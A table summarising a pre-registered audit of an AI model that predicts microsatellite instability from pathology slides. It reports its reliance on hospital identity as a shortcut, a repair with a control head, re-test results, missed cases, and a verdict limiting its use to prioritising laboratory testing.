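| Cues, declared before testing | Permitted: tissue changes caused by MSI. Forbidden: hospital, stain, scanner, BRAF status. Doubtful: tumour grade |
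| Limits, set before testing | Excess vulnerability of at most 0.02; at most 2% of MSI cases missed |
| Test data | 1,200 patients, 300 from each of four hospitals; 180 have MSI (30%, 20%, 7% and 3% by hospital) |
| Leakage | No patients shared with the head's training data. Overlap with the encoder's pretraining data undecidable, because the developer has not disclosed them |
| AUROC, all patients | 0.86; hospital-only baseline 0.73 |
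| AUROC within hospitals | 0.81 on average; imprecise at the hospital with only 10 MSI cases |
| Probe for hospital | 97% correct; guessing gives 25% |
| Reversal of the hospital link | Original head: 0.86 aligned, 0.64 reversed. Control head: 0.81 and 0.80. Excess vulnerability 0.21, so the model relies on the hospital |
| Edited slides | Replacing tumour with normal tissue changed 71 of 80 correct positive results; replacing normal tissue with other normal tissue changed 4 of 80 |
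| Repair | Control head replaces the original head |
| Re-test | 600 patients from two unopened hospitals, 90 with MSI: AUROC 0.81 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.87) |
| Missed cases | The chosen threshold flags 344 of 600 patients and misses 9 of 90 MSI cases: 8 of 54 without a BRAF mutation and 1 of 36 with one |
| Not tested | Internal features, tissue fixation, section thickness |
| Open question | Possible reliance on BRAF status; too few cases to decide |
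| Verdict | Rejected as a replacement for the molecular test, and as a filter for who receives it. Accepted for deciding which samples the laboratory tests first, provided that it tests them all |
| Repeat the audit when | The encoder, head, scanner or staining protocol changes |
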